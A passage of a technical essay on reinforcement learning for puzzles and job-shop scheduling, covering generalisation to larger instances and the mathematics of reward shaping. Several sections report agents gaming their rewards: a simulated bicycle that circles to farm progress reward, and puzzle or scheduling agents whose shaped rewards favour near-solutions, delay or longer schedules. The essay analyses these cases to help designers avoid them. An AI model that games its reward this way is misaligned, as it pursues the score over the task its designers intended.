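| Rubik's cube, 3×3×3 | 5 scrambling turns | 83.8% |
| Rubik's cube, 3×3×3 | 7 scrambling turns | 21.3% |
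| Rubik's cube, 3×3×3 | 9 scrambling turns | 0% |
| Rubik's cube, 4×4×4 | 3 scrambling turns | 82.9% |
| Rubik's cube, 4×4×4 | 5 scrambling turns | 0% |

Bonnet and colleagues trained a new agent at every setting, so the table shows how much harder learning becomes. It doesn't measure size extrapolation, such as how well an agent trained on 10 items would pack 30. The results do set a useful limit, because an agent that learns nothing from cubes with nine scrambling turns has no success to carry over.

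The cube scores fall steeply partly because the agent seldom reaches the sparse reward by chance from a deeper scramble. But the number of possible scrambles doesn't fully explain the drop. The agent solved a fifth of the 3×3×3 cubes scrambled with seven turns and none of the 4×4×4 cubes scrambled with five, even though five turns on the 4×4×4 allow about 60 million sequences (36⁵), a tenth as many as seven turns on the 3×3×3 (18⁷). The larger cube also gives the agent's plain network more stickers to process.

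### From small puzzles to slightly larger ones

Estermann and colleagues tested size extrapolation in PUZZLES on three puzzles that random play solves at least a tenth of the time. In Netslide, the player slides rows and columns to join up the pieces of a network. In Same Game, the player removes groups of matching squares until the board is empty. In Untangle, the player moves points until no two lines cross. The agents trained with PPO and used a transformer, a type of neural network that can take inputs of different lengths.

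| Puzzle | Training size | Solved | Larger size | Solved | Solved by plain PPO trained at the larger size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netslide | 2×3 | 100% | 3×3 | 18.6% | 9.2% |
| Same Game | 2×3 | 99.8% | 5×5 | 9.4% | 30.5% |
| Untangle | 4 points | 99.8% | 6 points | 87.3% | 96.2% |

On Netslide, agents solved 18.6 per cent of the 3×3 puzzles on average, but results varied widely between training runs, from 23.3 per cent for the best agent to 11.2 per cent for the worst. The worst result is close to random play, so it gives no sign that anything carried over from the smaller puzzles in that run.

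Plain PPO (last column) solved only 9.2 per cent of the 3×3 puzzles even after training on that size, so the low score on Netslide partly reflects how hard the puzzle is to learn. The comparison isn't exact, because the plain agents used a different network.

The agent's 87.3 per cent success rate on six-point Untangle puzzles may greatly overstate how much of its skill carried over from the four-point puzzles it trained on. It took 39 steps on average at the training size but 3,340 with six points, although 150 are enough for a good player. The limit of 10,000 steps leaves a lot of room for wandering into a solution. The success rate of random play on the same six-point puzzles, under the same limit, would show how much of the score to credit to training.

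### Choosing the checkpoint on the test

During training, researchers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, and later pick one to evaluate. If they pick the one with the best score on the test puzzles, they make two mistakes.

A researcher who reports only the best checkpoint's score on large puzzles may be counting luck as skill. Suppose 20 checkpoints are each tested on 100 large puzzles, and each would solve 10 per cent of all such puzzles. The scores will vary by chance, and the best will typically be about 16 per cent, which overstates the agent's ability by more than half.

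Testing on a fresh set of large puzzles would remove the part of the result that was due to luck. The second mistake would remain, because large puzzles would still have helped to select the agent. The researcher therefore could not claim that the agent learned to solve them from small puzzles alone, which is what a size test is meant to establish.

Estermann and colleagues reported scores for checkpoints chosen with and without results from the larger puzzles. Using those results raised the score on Same Game from 9.4 to 18.1 per cent and on Untangle from 87.3 to 93.7 per cent, while Netslide barely changed. They suggest that agents may learn a more general policy partway through training and then overfit to the small puzzles. However, only the lower scores measure what someone could achieve without access to large puzzles.

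A cleaner procedure is to train on small puzzles, choose the checkpoint on slightly larger ones, and test on still larger ones. Grillo and colleagues, who included two of PUZZLES' designers, chose their checkpoints on puzzles about one size larger than those used in training, so their results are a clean test only at sizes above that.

### Six puzzles as graphs

Grillo and colleagues suspected that the poor results in PUZZLES had a lot to do with how the agent saw the board and moved on it. They picked six puzzles from the collection:

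- Light Up: place bulbs to light every empty square.
- Loopy: draw a single closed loop along the grid lines.
- Mosaic: colour squares to match the numbers around them.
- Net: rotate tiles to connect a network.
- Tents: place a tent beside each tree.
- Unruly: fill the grid with black and white squares, never three of one colour in a row.

In all six puzzles, a player can undo any mistake, and a larger grid needs no new symbols. Sudoku doesn't meet the second condition, because a 9×9 grid uses the digits 5 to 9, which never occur in a 4×4 grid. An agent trained only on 4×4 grids could therefore fail on 9×9 grids just because it had never seen those digits.

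They then turned each puzzle into a graph, a set of nodes with links between related ones. In Loopy, each grid line that the player can mark becomes a node, and the network chooses an action for it. Each square also becomes a node, which holds the square's clue and is linked to the nodes for the four lines around it. A 16×16 board has more nodes than a 4×4 board, but each part of it gives the network the same kind of input.

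A graph neural network stores a list of numbers h for each node. In each round, every node collects messages from its neighbours and updates its own numbers:

new hᵥ = φ(hᵥ, average of ψ(hᵤ, hᵥ, eᵤᵥ) over all neighbours u).

Here ψ computes the message from neighbour u, eᵤᵥ describes the link between the two nodes, and φ combines the messages with the information already stored at node v. φ and ψ are the same at every node, so the network can run on a board of any size. Grillo and colleagues used three rounds of message passing, so information can travel at most three links in a single pass.

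On new puzzles of the training size, the agents did much better than the best ones in PUZZLES.

| Puzzle | Graph network | Best agent in PUZZLES |
|---|---|---|
| Tents | 99.7% at 5×5 | 45.0% at 4×4 |
| Light Up | 99.3% at 5×5 | 99.1% at 3×3 |
| Mosaic | 100% at 4×4 | 29.4% at 3×3 |
| Loopy | 68.8% at 4×4 | 0% at 3×3 |
| Net | 99.8% at 4×4 | 100% at 2×2 |
| Unruly | 83.7% at 6×6 | 0% at 6×6 |

The graph doesn't fully explain this. The PUZZLES agents had to move a cursor from square to square, whereas here every node acts at once. Grillo and colleagues also rewarded partial progress. When they rewarded only solved puzzles, their agents learned almost nothing.

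The comparison with a transformer is more informative about the graph network because both models used the same nodes and actions. The transformer received each node's position on the board, encoded with sine and cosine waves, but not the links between nodes, so it had to learn which nodes affect each other. The graph network did much better, both at the training size and on larger boards.

This is evidence that the links help, but it doesn't show that transformers in general can't extrapolate. Larger boards use position codes that never came up in the transformer's training, and a different way of encoding positions might work better. The two networks were also trained with different batch sizes and learning rates.

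Grillo and colleagues also compared agents without memory to agents with memory, which pass a hidden state from one move to the next. The board shows everything an agent needs, but memory can still help because it lets information travel further than three links over several moves. The agents with memory solved more puzzles at the training size and slightly above it. On much larger boards, the agents without memory did better, and they solved a few puzzles with 16 times as many cells as in training. One possible reason is that larger puzzles take more moves, so the hidden state drifts to values that did not occur in training.

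Solving "a few" larger boards is not a high success rate, but we should expect some decline with size even if the agent uses the same method throughout. An agent that gets each cell right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would solve 85 per cent of boards with 16 cells but only 8 per cent of boards with 256. A falling score can come from a constant error rate per cell, which researchers could check by also reporting the share of correct cells.

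Each test used only 50 puzzles per size and three training runs. For the larger boards, Grillo and colleagues averaged the middle half of the results from all six puzzles. This makes the average more stable, but a puzzle on which the agents failed completely could have little effect on it.

### Harder puzzles on the same board

A puzzle can become harder without becoming larger. In Lights Out, some patterns are two presses from the goal and others are ten. In *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) trained agents on tasks with short solutions and tested them on tasks with longer ones. They used Lights Out and a puzzle in which the agent carries boxes to targets. In one version of the box puzzle, the agent practised moving boxes between neighbouring quarters of the board and was then tested on moving them to the diagonally opposite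 quarter.

They also proved a theorem about why such a test can reveal failures in an agent that performs perfectly in training. For some tasks, the best policy with a limited number of computing steps per move matches the optimal policy on every training problem but does arbitrarily worse on infinitely many longer problems. A policy with more computing steps can solve the longer problems too. The proof constructs a task with this property, so it doesn't establish that Lights Out has it.

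In the experiments, the main agent applied one small block of its network several times before each move. The block updates a list of numbers c by the rule

cᵢ₊₁ = fᵢcᵢ + (1 − fᵢ)Iᵢ,

where I is the newly computed content and f, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the old content to keep. Ghugare and colleagues compared this agent with a plain network of about the same size and with a deep residual network, which has a different set of weights at each layer. On the box tasks, the residual network had 3 million parameters and the repeated block 500,000. The repeated block did better than the plain network on all the longer tasks and better than the residual network on most of them.

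The residual network did at least as much computation per move, so computation can't explain its weaker results. A more likely explanation is that a block that runs many times has to learn a step that is useful every time. The block's design also matters, since repeating a residual block did not bring the same benefit.

A test of this kind is informative only if the agent has learned the training tasks. On the 4×5 Lights Out board, the repeated block solved 72 per cent of the training tasks, while the residual network solved 0.3 per cent. We would therefore learn nothing new if the residual network also failed on longer tasks.

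This result is compatible with that of Grillo and colleagues, whose agents did better without memory on very large boards. Ghugare's agent has more time to process the current board, but it starts again from zero before each move, so no memory of earlier boards can build up over a long solution.

### From 29 blocks to 488

The most impressive extrapolation to larger instances comes from *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner, 2026). One of its tasks is Blocksworld, in which an agent rearranges towers of blocks into a required set of towers, one block at a time. The agent trained on instances with at most 29 blocks, then solved all 90 test instances, the largest of which had 488 blocks, without any search.

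It did use search during training. The network estimates Q(s, a), the return after taking action a in state s, where each step costs 1 point. A weighted A* search explores the pairs with the highest value of g + 2Q, where g is minus the number of steps so far. If the search finds the goal, its solution shows what return is at least possible from each state along the way. Aichmüller and colleagues use that return, R, to correct the network's target:

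target = max(R, −1 + highest Q in the next state).

If the search finds a 12-step solution, for example, the target can't fall below −12. Better estimates make the next search more efficient, which in turn produces better targets. Unlike DeepCubeA, the method doesn't need to work backwards from the goal.

Aichmüller and colleagues tested ten planning tasks from a 2023 competition and trained a separate network for each. Six of them show how much the results vary. LAMA is a well-known classical planner.

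| Task | Largest training instance | Largest test instance | Solved without search | Solved with search | Solved by LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 blocks | 488 blocks | 100% | 79% | 61% |
| Spanner | 28 objects | 833 objects | 100% | 27% | 33% |
| Transport | 34 objects | 453 objects | 73% | 57% | 77% |
| Satellite | 27 objects | 596 objects | 61% | 33% | 100% |
| Rovers | 28 objects | 596 objects | 24% | 11% | 79% |
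| Sokoban | 11×11 grid | 99×99 grid | 14% | 32% | 44% |

Search often made the results worse here, although it had made up for the network's errors on the Rubik's cube. A large instance has an enormous number of possible actions, and the search had to stop after one hour or 10,000 expanded states. Aichmüller and colleagues also found that the network remained good at ranking the actions in one state, which is all an agent without search needs, but became worse at comparing states from different parts of the search.

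The failures on Satellite and Rovers have a different cause. These domains need distinctions that this type of graph network can't make, however much it is trained. For example, it can't tell a ring of six identical nodes from two separate rings of three. Every node has two neighbours that look just like it, so message passing gives all the nodes the same numbers in both cases.

The agent failed completely on the 24 puzzle, a 5×5 sliding puzzle. Its search never reached the goal during training, so the network had no successful solution to learn from. Because exploration failed, the test can't show how well the agent would have generalised.

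PushWorld, another puzzle about pushing objects, tests agents on puzzles that are both harder than the training puzzles and from a different source. An agent trained on computer-generated puzzles solved 93 of 200 new ones without search, but only 5 of 63 harder puzzles designed by people. With search, it solved all 200 of the generated puzzles and 48 of the 63 designed by people. The agent lost most of its ability to solve puzzles without search when it moved to the hand-made ones, but its network could still guide a search.

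For the competition tasks, Aichmüller and colleagues trained five networks and reported the one that did best on separate validation instances. An average training run may therefore do worse than the reported results. In a comparison with an earlier method, they also used some of the test instances to choose checkpoints, so those scores are less reliable. The Blocksworld result with 488 blocks doesn't have this problem.

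None of these experiments supports the claim that an agent trained on one puzzle can solve a different one. Grillo and colleagues trained a new agent for each puzzle, and DeepCubeA also needed a new network for each of its puzzles. In Aichmüller's design, each type of relation, such as "block x is on block y", has its own small network, so an agent trained on Blocksworld cannot process a relation that occurs only in Sokoban. Even within PushWorld, the researchers had to leave out five of the hand-made puzzles because those puzzles contained a relation absent from training.

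### Did the agent learn an algorithm?

In Blocksworld, 90 successes out of 90 are strong evidence that training found an algorithm that works at every size, or something close to one, but the algorithm need not be sophisticated. A person can solve any instance by putting all the blocks on the table and then building the required towers from the bottom up. No block moves more than twice, and each move takes two actions (picking the block up and putting it down), so 488 blocks need at most 1,952 actions. The longest example solution supplied with the test set has 1,786. An instance with 488 blocks therefore takes many more actions than one with 29, but the individual decisions need not be harder.

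In Spanner, a worker has to collect single-use spanners on the way to a gate and can't go back for more. Picking up every spanner always works, although it wastes steps. Aichmüller and colleagues think this simple rule may explain why their agent solved every test instance even though its training was unstable. Finding the shortest plan is harder, and a success rate doesn't show whether an agent can do it.

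The architecture contributes a lot. A graph network applies the same functions to every block, so any rule it learns for 29 blocks also applies to 488. But training still has to find a general rule. When Aichmüller and colleagues trained the same type of network with a method modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, it solved only 31 per cent of the Blocksworld instances and none in six of the ten tasks.

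In puzzles such as Unruly and Light Up, Grillo's graph marks the cells that currently break a rule. A better baseline for measuring how much training adds would randomly change only those cells until no marks remain. If it solved nearly as many large boards as the trained agent, the marks would explain most of the agent's success. Böther's test similarly replaced a network's estimates with random numbers.

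Researchers could also build instances that a purely local rule can't solve. Loopy requires a single loop, and a board with one long loop can look the same around a given cell as a board with two separate loops. A network with three rounds of message passing and no memory can't tell them apart in one pass, unless the environment marks the second loop as a mistake. An agent that handles both boards correctly must have passed information across the grid, which is much stronger evidence of a general method than solving another thousand random boards.

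No finite set of tests can prove that a rule works at every size. Aichmüller and colleagues point to symbolic methods that produce policies people can read and prove correct, but these methods don't scale well. For neural agents, the best available evidence is the success rate plotted over many sizes, together with the optimality gap or the number of steps. The success rate alone doesn't show whether a rule finds the shortest solution or wastes moves.

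## When does a step-by-step reward change the goal?

An agent that earns a reward only for solved puzzles may never receive one. Grillo's agents learned almost nothing that way, and Jumanji's A2C agent solved none of the cubes with nine scrambling turns. Designers therefore often use reward shaping, which also rewards progress, such as a tile in its proper place or an hour in which few jobs have to wait. But the policy that earns the most reward for progress may not be the one that solves the most puzzles.

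### Progress rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of progress reward that avoids this risk. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which should be higher for states that seem closer to the goal. For each move from s to s′, the agent receives

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the original reward. Ng and colleagues proved that the best policies stay the same whatever potential the designer picks. A badly chosen potential can slow learning down, but it can't change what the agent should finally learn.

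To see why, add up the extra rewards over three moves, discounting later ones as usual:

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

Every potential in the middle occurs once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the two ends remain. For an episode of N moves,

new return = original return + γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(starting state).

The starting potential is the same for every policy, so it can't affect which one is best. The final-state term shrinks to zero if the task goes on forever, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded.

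Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: unless the designer knows more about the task, any other addition, except one that only rescales the whole reward, may make a worse policy look best. Other progress rewards can still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular puzzle, but someone has to check that they do.

### Final states and time limits

Attempts at a puzzle end, so the potential of the final state matters. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, so the agent should take the second. But if the agent starts from a potential of 0, the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, and the first exit looks better for any γ above about 0.1.

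The remedy is to set the potential to zero in the state where the episode ends. The agent then gives back on its last move whatever potential it has built up. The same applies when a time limit ends the episode, because the agent's moves determine which state it is in then. A state's potential needs to be zero only in episodes that end there. Grześ had earlier suggested omitting the shaping reward on the last move, but that fails because the same difference in potential can arise one move before.

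The four-item knapsack from the beginning shows both the discount and the final correction at work. Take the sparse reward as the original one and let the potential be the value of the items in the bag, or zero once the episode is over. Without discounting, packing B and then C earns 6 and then 11 − 6 = 5. These are exactly the dense rewards, so for legal packings Jumanji's dense reward is a correct shaping of the sparse one. With γ = 0.5, the dense reward puts the worse legal bag first, as before, but correct shaping keeps the right order:

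| Moves | Sparse return | Dense return | Return with correct shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, then C (value 11) | 5.5 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| A, then D (value 10) | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| A, then B (illegal) | 0 | 8 | 0 |

With correct shaping, packing A earns γ × 8 = 4 instead of 8. If the agent then tries to pack B, the episode ends and the agent loses the 8 points of potential, or 4 after discounting.

A constant bonus for every move can change the best policy in a task that ends. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that such a bonus is equivalent to a constant potential, so it is harmless in a task without an end. With γ = 0.9, a bonus of 1 per move corresponds to a potential of −10 everywhere. To keep the original goal in a task that ends, the designer would have to give the agent 10 points on its last move,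 which makes up for the future bonuses it loses by finishing. Without those points, the agent may do better by putting off the solution.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a paper on rewards written by language models, warns of the same problem with bonuses an agent can collect at every step. A one-time bonus for a milestone can't pile up this way, but it may still make a detour worthwhile. For instance, a bonus for completing the top row of a sliding puzzle favours routes that complete that row early, even if a shorter solution leaves it until last.

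### What safe shaping cannot supply

The cancellation that keeps the goal unchanged also limits what shaping can do. Suppose a puzzle rewards only the solution and the potential is zero at the end of every episode. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that all attempts that miss the goal then have the same return. An agent that gets within one move of the solution earns no more total reward than one that wanders. Müller and Kudenko conclude that the incentive to finish must come from the original reward, since shaping can't create it.

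Shaping helps by changing what the agent tries first. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved that, for several common algorithms, adding potential-based shaping rewards produces the same updates as adding the potential to the initial value estimates instead, so the potential acts as a first guess at how good each state is.

The ideal potential is the true value function. Suppose each turn of a Rubik's cube has a reward of −1, and the potential is minus the exact number of turns to the solution. A turn on a shortest route then earns −1 + 1 = 0, while a turn in the wrong direction earns −1 − 1 = −2, so the agent can tell them apart immediately. But a designer who can compute this potential can already solve the cube. The ideal potential also doesn't guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko tested it on a 25×25 grid, and the agent failed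 to settle on a good route within 100,000 steps when its initial estimates were all 1 or all −1.

In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) distinguishes whether shaping preserves the best policy from whether it makes a task easier to learn. Researchers have clear conditions for the first, but much less theory on the second.

### Almost solving a sliding puzzle

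Jumanji's sliding puzzle gives the agent +1 for each newly correct tile and −1 for each newly wrong one. This looks like potential-based shaping, with the number of correct tiles as the potential. But the tile reward doesn't accompany a reward for solving the puzzle. It replaces it, and the potential doesn't drop to zero at the end. Without discounting, the return is therefore

correct tiles at the end − correct tiles at the start.

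If the potential did drop to zero, every attempt from the same start would have the same return, so the agent would have nothing to learn. Its only incentive comes from the term that Grześ's correction removes, so its goal is now to have as many tiles as possible in place when time runs out.

Solving the puzzle still earns the highest return, but a failed attempt can earn almost as much. A thoroughly mixed 5×5 board has about one of its 24 tiles in place by chance, so solving it earns about 23 points. Suppose an agent gets stuck with the empty square in its corner and three tiles in each other's places. (Having only two tiles misplaced is impossible, because no sequence of moves swaps just two.) The agent has 21 correct tiles and a return of about 20, or 87 per cent of the maximum. To gain the last three points, it must first lose some by moving correct tiles out of the way.

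Discounting makes this worse. Rearranging the sum shows that the discounted return is a weighted average of the number of correct tiles after each move, minus the number at the start. The last move has weight γᴺ⁻¹ and each earlier move k has weight (1 − γ)γᵏ⁻¹, so among the moves before the last, earlier positions count more.

Suppose γ = 0.99 and two agents each have 8 tiles in place for the first 99 moves. From move 100 on, the first agent keeps 20 tiles in place but never solves the puzzle. The second stays at 8 until it solves the puzzle on move 200. The first agent's weighted average is 12.4 and the second's is 10.2, so the agent that never solves the puzzle has the higher return.

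How researchers report results can hide the difference. For this puzzle, Bonnet and colleagues measure the share of tiles placed correctly, with 1 as the optimum, but for the cube and Sudoku they measure the share of puzzles solved. An agent that always stops three tiles short would score 88 per cent on the first measure and zero on the second.

Sokoban, in the same suite, also rewards partial progress, with +1 for each box pushed onto a target and −1 for each box pushed off. But it adds 10 points for solving the level and subtracts 0.1 for every step. If no box starts on a target, placing three of the four boxes earns 3 points before step penalties, while a full solution earns 14. The bonus for solving doesn't meet the conditions of the theorem, but it gives the agent much less reason to settle for a partial solution. For a strict guarantee in the sliding puzzle, the designer could restore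 the reward for solving, use γ in the tile reward and subtract the tile points at the end.

### A frequent reward with little information

In Jumanji's job-shop environment, the reward is −1 at every time step except the last. The undiscounted return is therefore 1 minus the makespan, so maximizing it still minimizes the makespan.

The reward is dense, but it gives little information about which decisions were good. A good assignment and a bad one both earn −1, and they differ only in their effect on how long the episode lasts. An agent that received minus the makespan as a single reward at the end would learn just as much. In both cases, the agent has to learn, through its value function, which early choice made the schedule long.

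Discounting keeps individual schedules in the right order here, since each extra step still lowers the return, but it can make the differences tiny. Schedules with 50 and 60 penalties have returns of −50 and −60 without discounting, but −9.95 and −9.98 with γ = 0.9. That difference would be hard for an agent to detect amid the ordinary variation between episodes.

A negative reward at each step also gives an agent a reason to end the episode early, which it could do by making an illegal move. InstaDeep's penalty of 960 for such a move is larger than the step penalties the agent would avoid. But a penalty doesn't always prevent this behaviour, as the unmasked agent in OR-Gym's virtual-machine task showed.

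### Two jobs and four rewards

Other researchers have tried to design rewards that give a job-shop agent more information at each step. A small example shows whether these rewards still favour the shortest schedule. Job A needs machine 1 for one hour. Job B needs machine 1 for two hours and then machine 2 for eight. The only real decision is which job uses machine 1 first.

If A goes first, B starts an hour late and finishes at hour 11. If B goes first, A finishes at hour 3 and B at hour 10. The table gives the undiscounted returns, and its first row uses a reward with a penalty for every hour.

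| Reward | A first (makespan 11) | B first (makespan 10) | Higher return |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 per hour | −11 | −10 | B first |
| Change in estimated makespan | −1 | 0 | B first |
| Scheduled area, idle time counted to the end | 0 | 2 | B first |
| −1 per waiting job per hour | −1 | −2 | A first |

**Change in estimated makespan.** L2D, the learned dispatcher from 2020, used this reward, which Ariño Fernández describes in his review of the field. In each state, the program calculates a lower bound H on the makespan. For operations not yet scheduled, it considers only their order within each job and ignores queues at the machines. The reward is H before the decision minus H after it. Without discounting, the middle terms cancel and the return is

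H(start) − makespan.

The initial estimate is fixed, so the goal is again the shortest schedule. The sliding-tile reward has the same structure, but here the quantity that remains at the end is the one the designer wants to minimise.

In the example, H starts at 10 because B alone takes ten hours. If the agent schedules A first, H stays at 10 and rises to 11 only when the agent schedules B, now delayed, on machine 1. The agent is therefore penalized one decision after the mistake, which is still much sooner than the end of a long schedule.

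With discounting, the cancellation is no longer exact. Suppose one schedule raises the estimate by 5 hours at the first decision and another raises it by 8 hours at the tenth. With γ = 0.9, their returns are −5 and −3.1, so the schedule that is three hours longer gets the higher return. Ariño Fernández found that studies of standard job shops usually set γ to 1. The one exception used 0.9 but gave a single reward for the final makespan, so discounting can't reorder the schedules if they all take the same number of decisions.

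**Scheduled area.** Tassel and colleagues reward each operation by its length and subtract the idle time that arises on all the machines before the next decision. Let P be the total processing time of all operations, m the number of machines and C the makespan. If the environment counts idle time on every machine from the start to the end of the schedule, then

idle time = mC − P, so return = P − (mC − P) = 2P − mC.

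P and m are fixed for a given instance, so with γ = 1, which Tassel and colleagues used, the shortest schedule has the highest return. In the example, P = 11 and m = 2, so the returns are 22 − 22 = 0 and 22 − 20 = 2.

Tassel and colleagues call their criterion "different from minimizing the make-span", though closely related to it. The two are equivalent if the environment still counts idle time after it has assigned the last operation. Their formula covers all machines, which supports the equivalence, but they don't specify whether the environment counts this final idle time. If it doesn't, the return becomes 2P − mC plus the uncounted idle time. This extra amount varies between schedules, so a longer schedule with a lot of unused time at the end could earn a higher return than a shorter one.

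The reward has a second weakness, which Tassel and colleagues acknowledge. When the agent assigns several jobs at the same moment, time moves forward only after the last assignment, so that assignment receives the penalty for all the idle time. They rely on a learning method that looks several steps ahead to spread the penalty across the assignments.

*Learning to Schedule Job-Shop Problems* (Park, Chun and colleagues, 2021) subtracts one point for every waiting job at each time step. The paper calls the total "strongly associated" with the makespan and sets γ to 1. But in the example, an agent that maximizes this reward will choose the schedule with A first, which has one hour of waiting and takes 11 hours, over the schedule with B first, which has two hours of waiting and takes 10.

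The gap can be much larger, for example if eight separate one-hour jobs on machine 1 replace A. If B goes first, everything finishes by hour 10, with 44 hours of waiting in total. If B goes last, the waiting falls to 36 hours, the lowest possible, but B finishes at hour 18. The schedule with the highest return therefore takes 80 per cent longer than necessary.

The waiting reward does correspond to a sensible goal. Until a job is finished, it is either on a machine or waiting, so minimising total waiting time also minimises the average finishing time. In the two-job example, that average is 6 hours with A first and 6.5 with B first. A workshop with a different customer for each job might prefer to run A first, while a factory that ships everything together would want B first.

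Park and colleagues' trained scheduler produced shorter schedules than common dispatching rules on benchmark instances, so the association between waiting and makespan was close enough to be useful there. That result doesn't guarantee the same for an order book with one long job and many short ones. To keep the hourly feedback without changing the goal, a designer could add back all the waiting penalties at the end and give a final reward of minus the makespan. The returns in the example would then be −11 and −10.

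Some software lets users switch between such rewards with a single setting. JobShopLib, Ariño Fernández's library, offers one reward based on makespan and another based on idle time. The settings in graph-jsp-env include versions named after Zhang, Tassel and Samsonov, and a custom option (*Source code for graph_jsp_env.disjunctive_graph_jsp_env*). Returns from different settings are not comparable, so a fair comparison has to use the makespan of the finished schedules.

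### The bicycle that went in circles

The best-known case of an agent exploiting a progress reward involves a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance and ride to a goal. When they rewarded it for progress towards the goal, it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly.

Such a loop gains points if riding towards the goal earns them and riding away loses none. Grześ writes that early work on shaping often found agents returning to a rewarded area again and again because leaving it carried no penalty. With a potential-based reward and no discounting, a full circle earns zero because the agent ends with the same potential it started with.

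The sliding puzzle would have the same flaw without its −1 for newly wrong tiles. An agent could push one tile into place, pull it out and push it back, earning a point on every second move. In 200 moves, it would collect 100 points, compared with 23 for putting each misplaced tile in position once. The −1 removes that incentive, but an agent could still settle three tiles short of the solution.

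You can't detect this kind of failure from a rising return, because the circling bicycle's return rises too. Tassel and colleagues used a better check by plotting the makespan alongside the reward during training. On Taillard's instances, the average makespan fell as the average reward rose, so the agent's schedules were actually improving.

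## How much do sparse and dense rewards change which agent looks better?

A return can mislead both when you follow one agent through training and when you compare two agents. Suppose two agents play Jumanji's 5×5 sliding puzzle, starting from boards with one of the 24 tiles in place. Agent A solves 30 per cent of the boards and ends its failed attempts with 5 tiles in place. Agent B never solves a board but always ends with 20 tiles in place.

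| Reward | Agent A's average return | Agent B's average return | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse: 1 for a solved board | 0.3 | 0 | A |
| Dense: points for correct tiles | 9.7 | 19 | B |

The agents play identically in both rows, so the reversal comes entirely from the scoring. The rows also use different scales, so A's 9.7 and 0.3 are scores for the same performance.

The reward also affects what an agent learns. An agent's score depends heavily on whether it ever finds a solution when the reward is sparse, but on how well it follows the intermediate rewards, and where they lead it, when the reward is dense. If one agent trains with a sparse reward and another with a dense one, a difference between their scores may have little to do with their learning algorithms.

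### The wait for the first reward

If random play solves a puzzle with probability p in each attempt, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, and the chance of no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 3 per cent, the average wait is 33 attempts, and the chance of at least one success in 99 attempts is 95 per cent. That is a short wait for a program that plays millions of moves.

For an agent that acts at random, the wait for a sparse reward grows exponentially with the number of squares. In Mosaic, one of the six puzzles that Grillo and colleagues turned into graphs, the player has to colour every square black or white. At each step, the agent can colour, clear or leave alone every square at once. If it chooses at random, each square is soon equally likely to be black, white or empty. The probability that all 16 squares of a 4×4 board are right at a given step is then 1 in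 3¹⁶, or about 1 in 43 million.

An agent that played at random throughout the 2 million training steps would have less than a 5 per cent chance of earning even one sparse reward. If it earned a point for each correct square instead, it would have a 99 per cent chance of a reward on its first move.

Estermann and colleagues trained at least eight algorithms on PUZZLES, giving a reward only at the end of an attempt and none if the attempt hit the step limit. Four of the algorithms, including A2C, did worse than random play. This ranking reflects how well the algorithms cope with rare rewards, and it might change if rewards were more frequent. Rewards were rare in most of the puzzles. At the easiest level meant for people, random play earned a reward at least a tenth of the time only in the three puzzles used in the size test.

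But a reward at the end of an attempt can still be frequent. In *Boosting Reinforcement Learning in 3D Visuospatial Tasks Through Human-Informed Curriculum Design*, Solbach and Tsotsos (2025) had an agent look at two three-dimensional objects and decide whether they were the same. It gained 1 point for a correct answer and lost 1 for a wrong one. Guessing is right half the time, so rewards come often, but an agent trained with PPO still did no better than guessing once it had 12 or more viewpoints to choose from.

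Solbach and Tsotsos split the training into lessons, ordered by how well people did on each kind of object pair. With 12 viewpoints, the agent then reached an average of 98 per cent, excluding runs that failed to train. An agent rewarded for a lucky guess learns little about where to look, so it can be rewarded often and still learn almost nothing.

### Points for correct squares

Grillo and colleagues compared a sparse reward with two dense ones. Their "iterative" reward counts the squares that match the solution:

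Q = Σᵢ δ(gᵢ, ĝᵢ)

Here gᵢ is the current content of square i, ĝᵢ is its content in the solution, and δ is 1 if the two are the same and 0 otherwise. After each move, the agent receives

reward = max(0, Q of the new board − highest Q so far).

The agent loses no reward by moving away from the solution, so it can back out of a dead end. It also can't collect extra reward by undoing and repeating a good move, because only a new record earns reward.

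The "partial" reward has the same form, but it counts a correct square only if the square isn't involved in a rule violation:

Q̃ = Σᵢ δ(gᵢ, ĝᵢ) · C(gᵢ)

C is 0 for a square involved in a violation and 1 for every other square. Suppose the solution for three neighbouring squares in Unruly is black, black, white. An agent first colours all three black, which is illegal, and then corrects the last one.

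| Board | Q | Iterative reward | Q̃ | Partial reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| Black, black, black | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Black, black, white | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Both rewards add up to 3 before discounting, but Grillo and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.5. The detour through the illegal position therefore returns 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 under the iterative reward and 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 under the partial one. Going straight to the solution returns 3 under both, so the detour reduces the return three times as much under the partial reward (by 1.5 instead of 0.5).

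Agents trained with the sparse reward failed even on boards of the training size. Agents trained with either dense reward solved about the same share of puzzles at that size and on slightly larger boards. On boards with roughly 4 and 9 times as many squares, agents trained with the partial reward did slightly better than those trained with the other dense reward.

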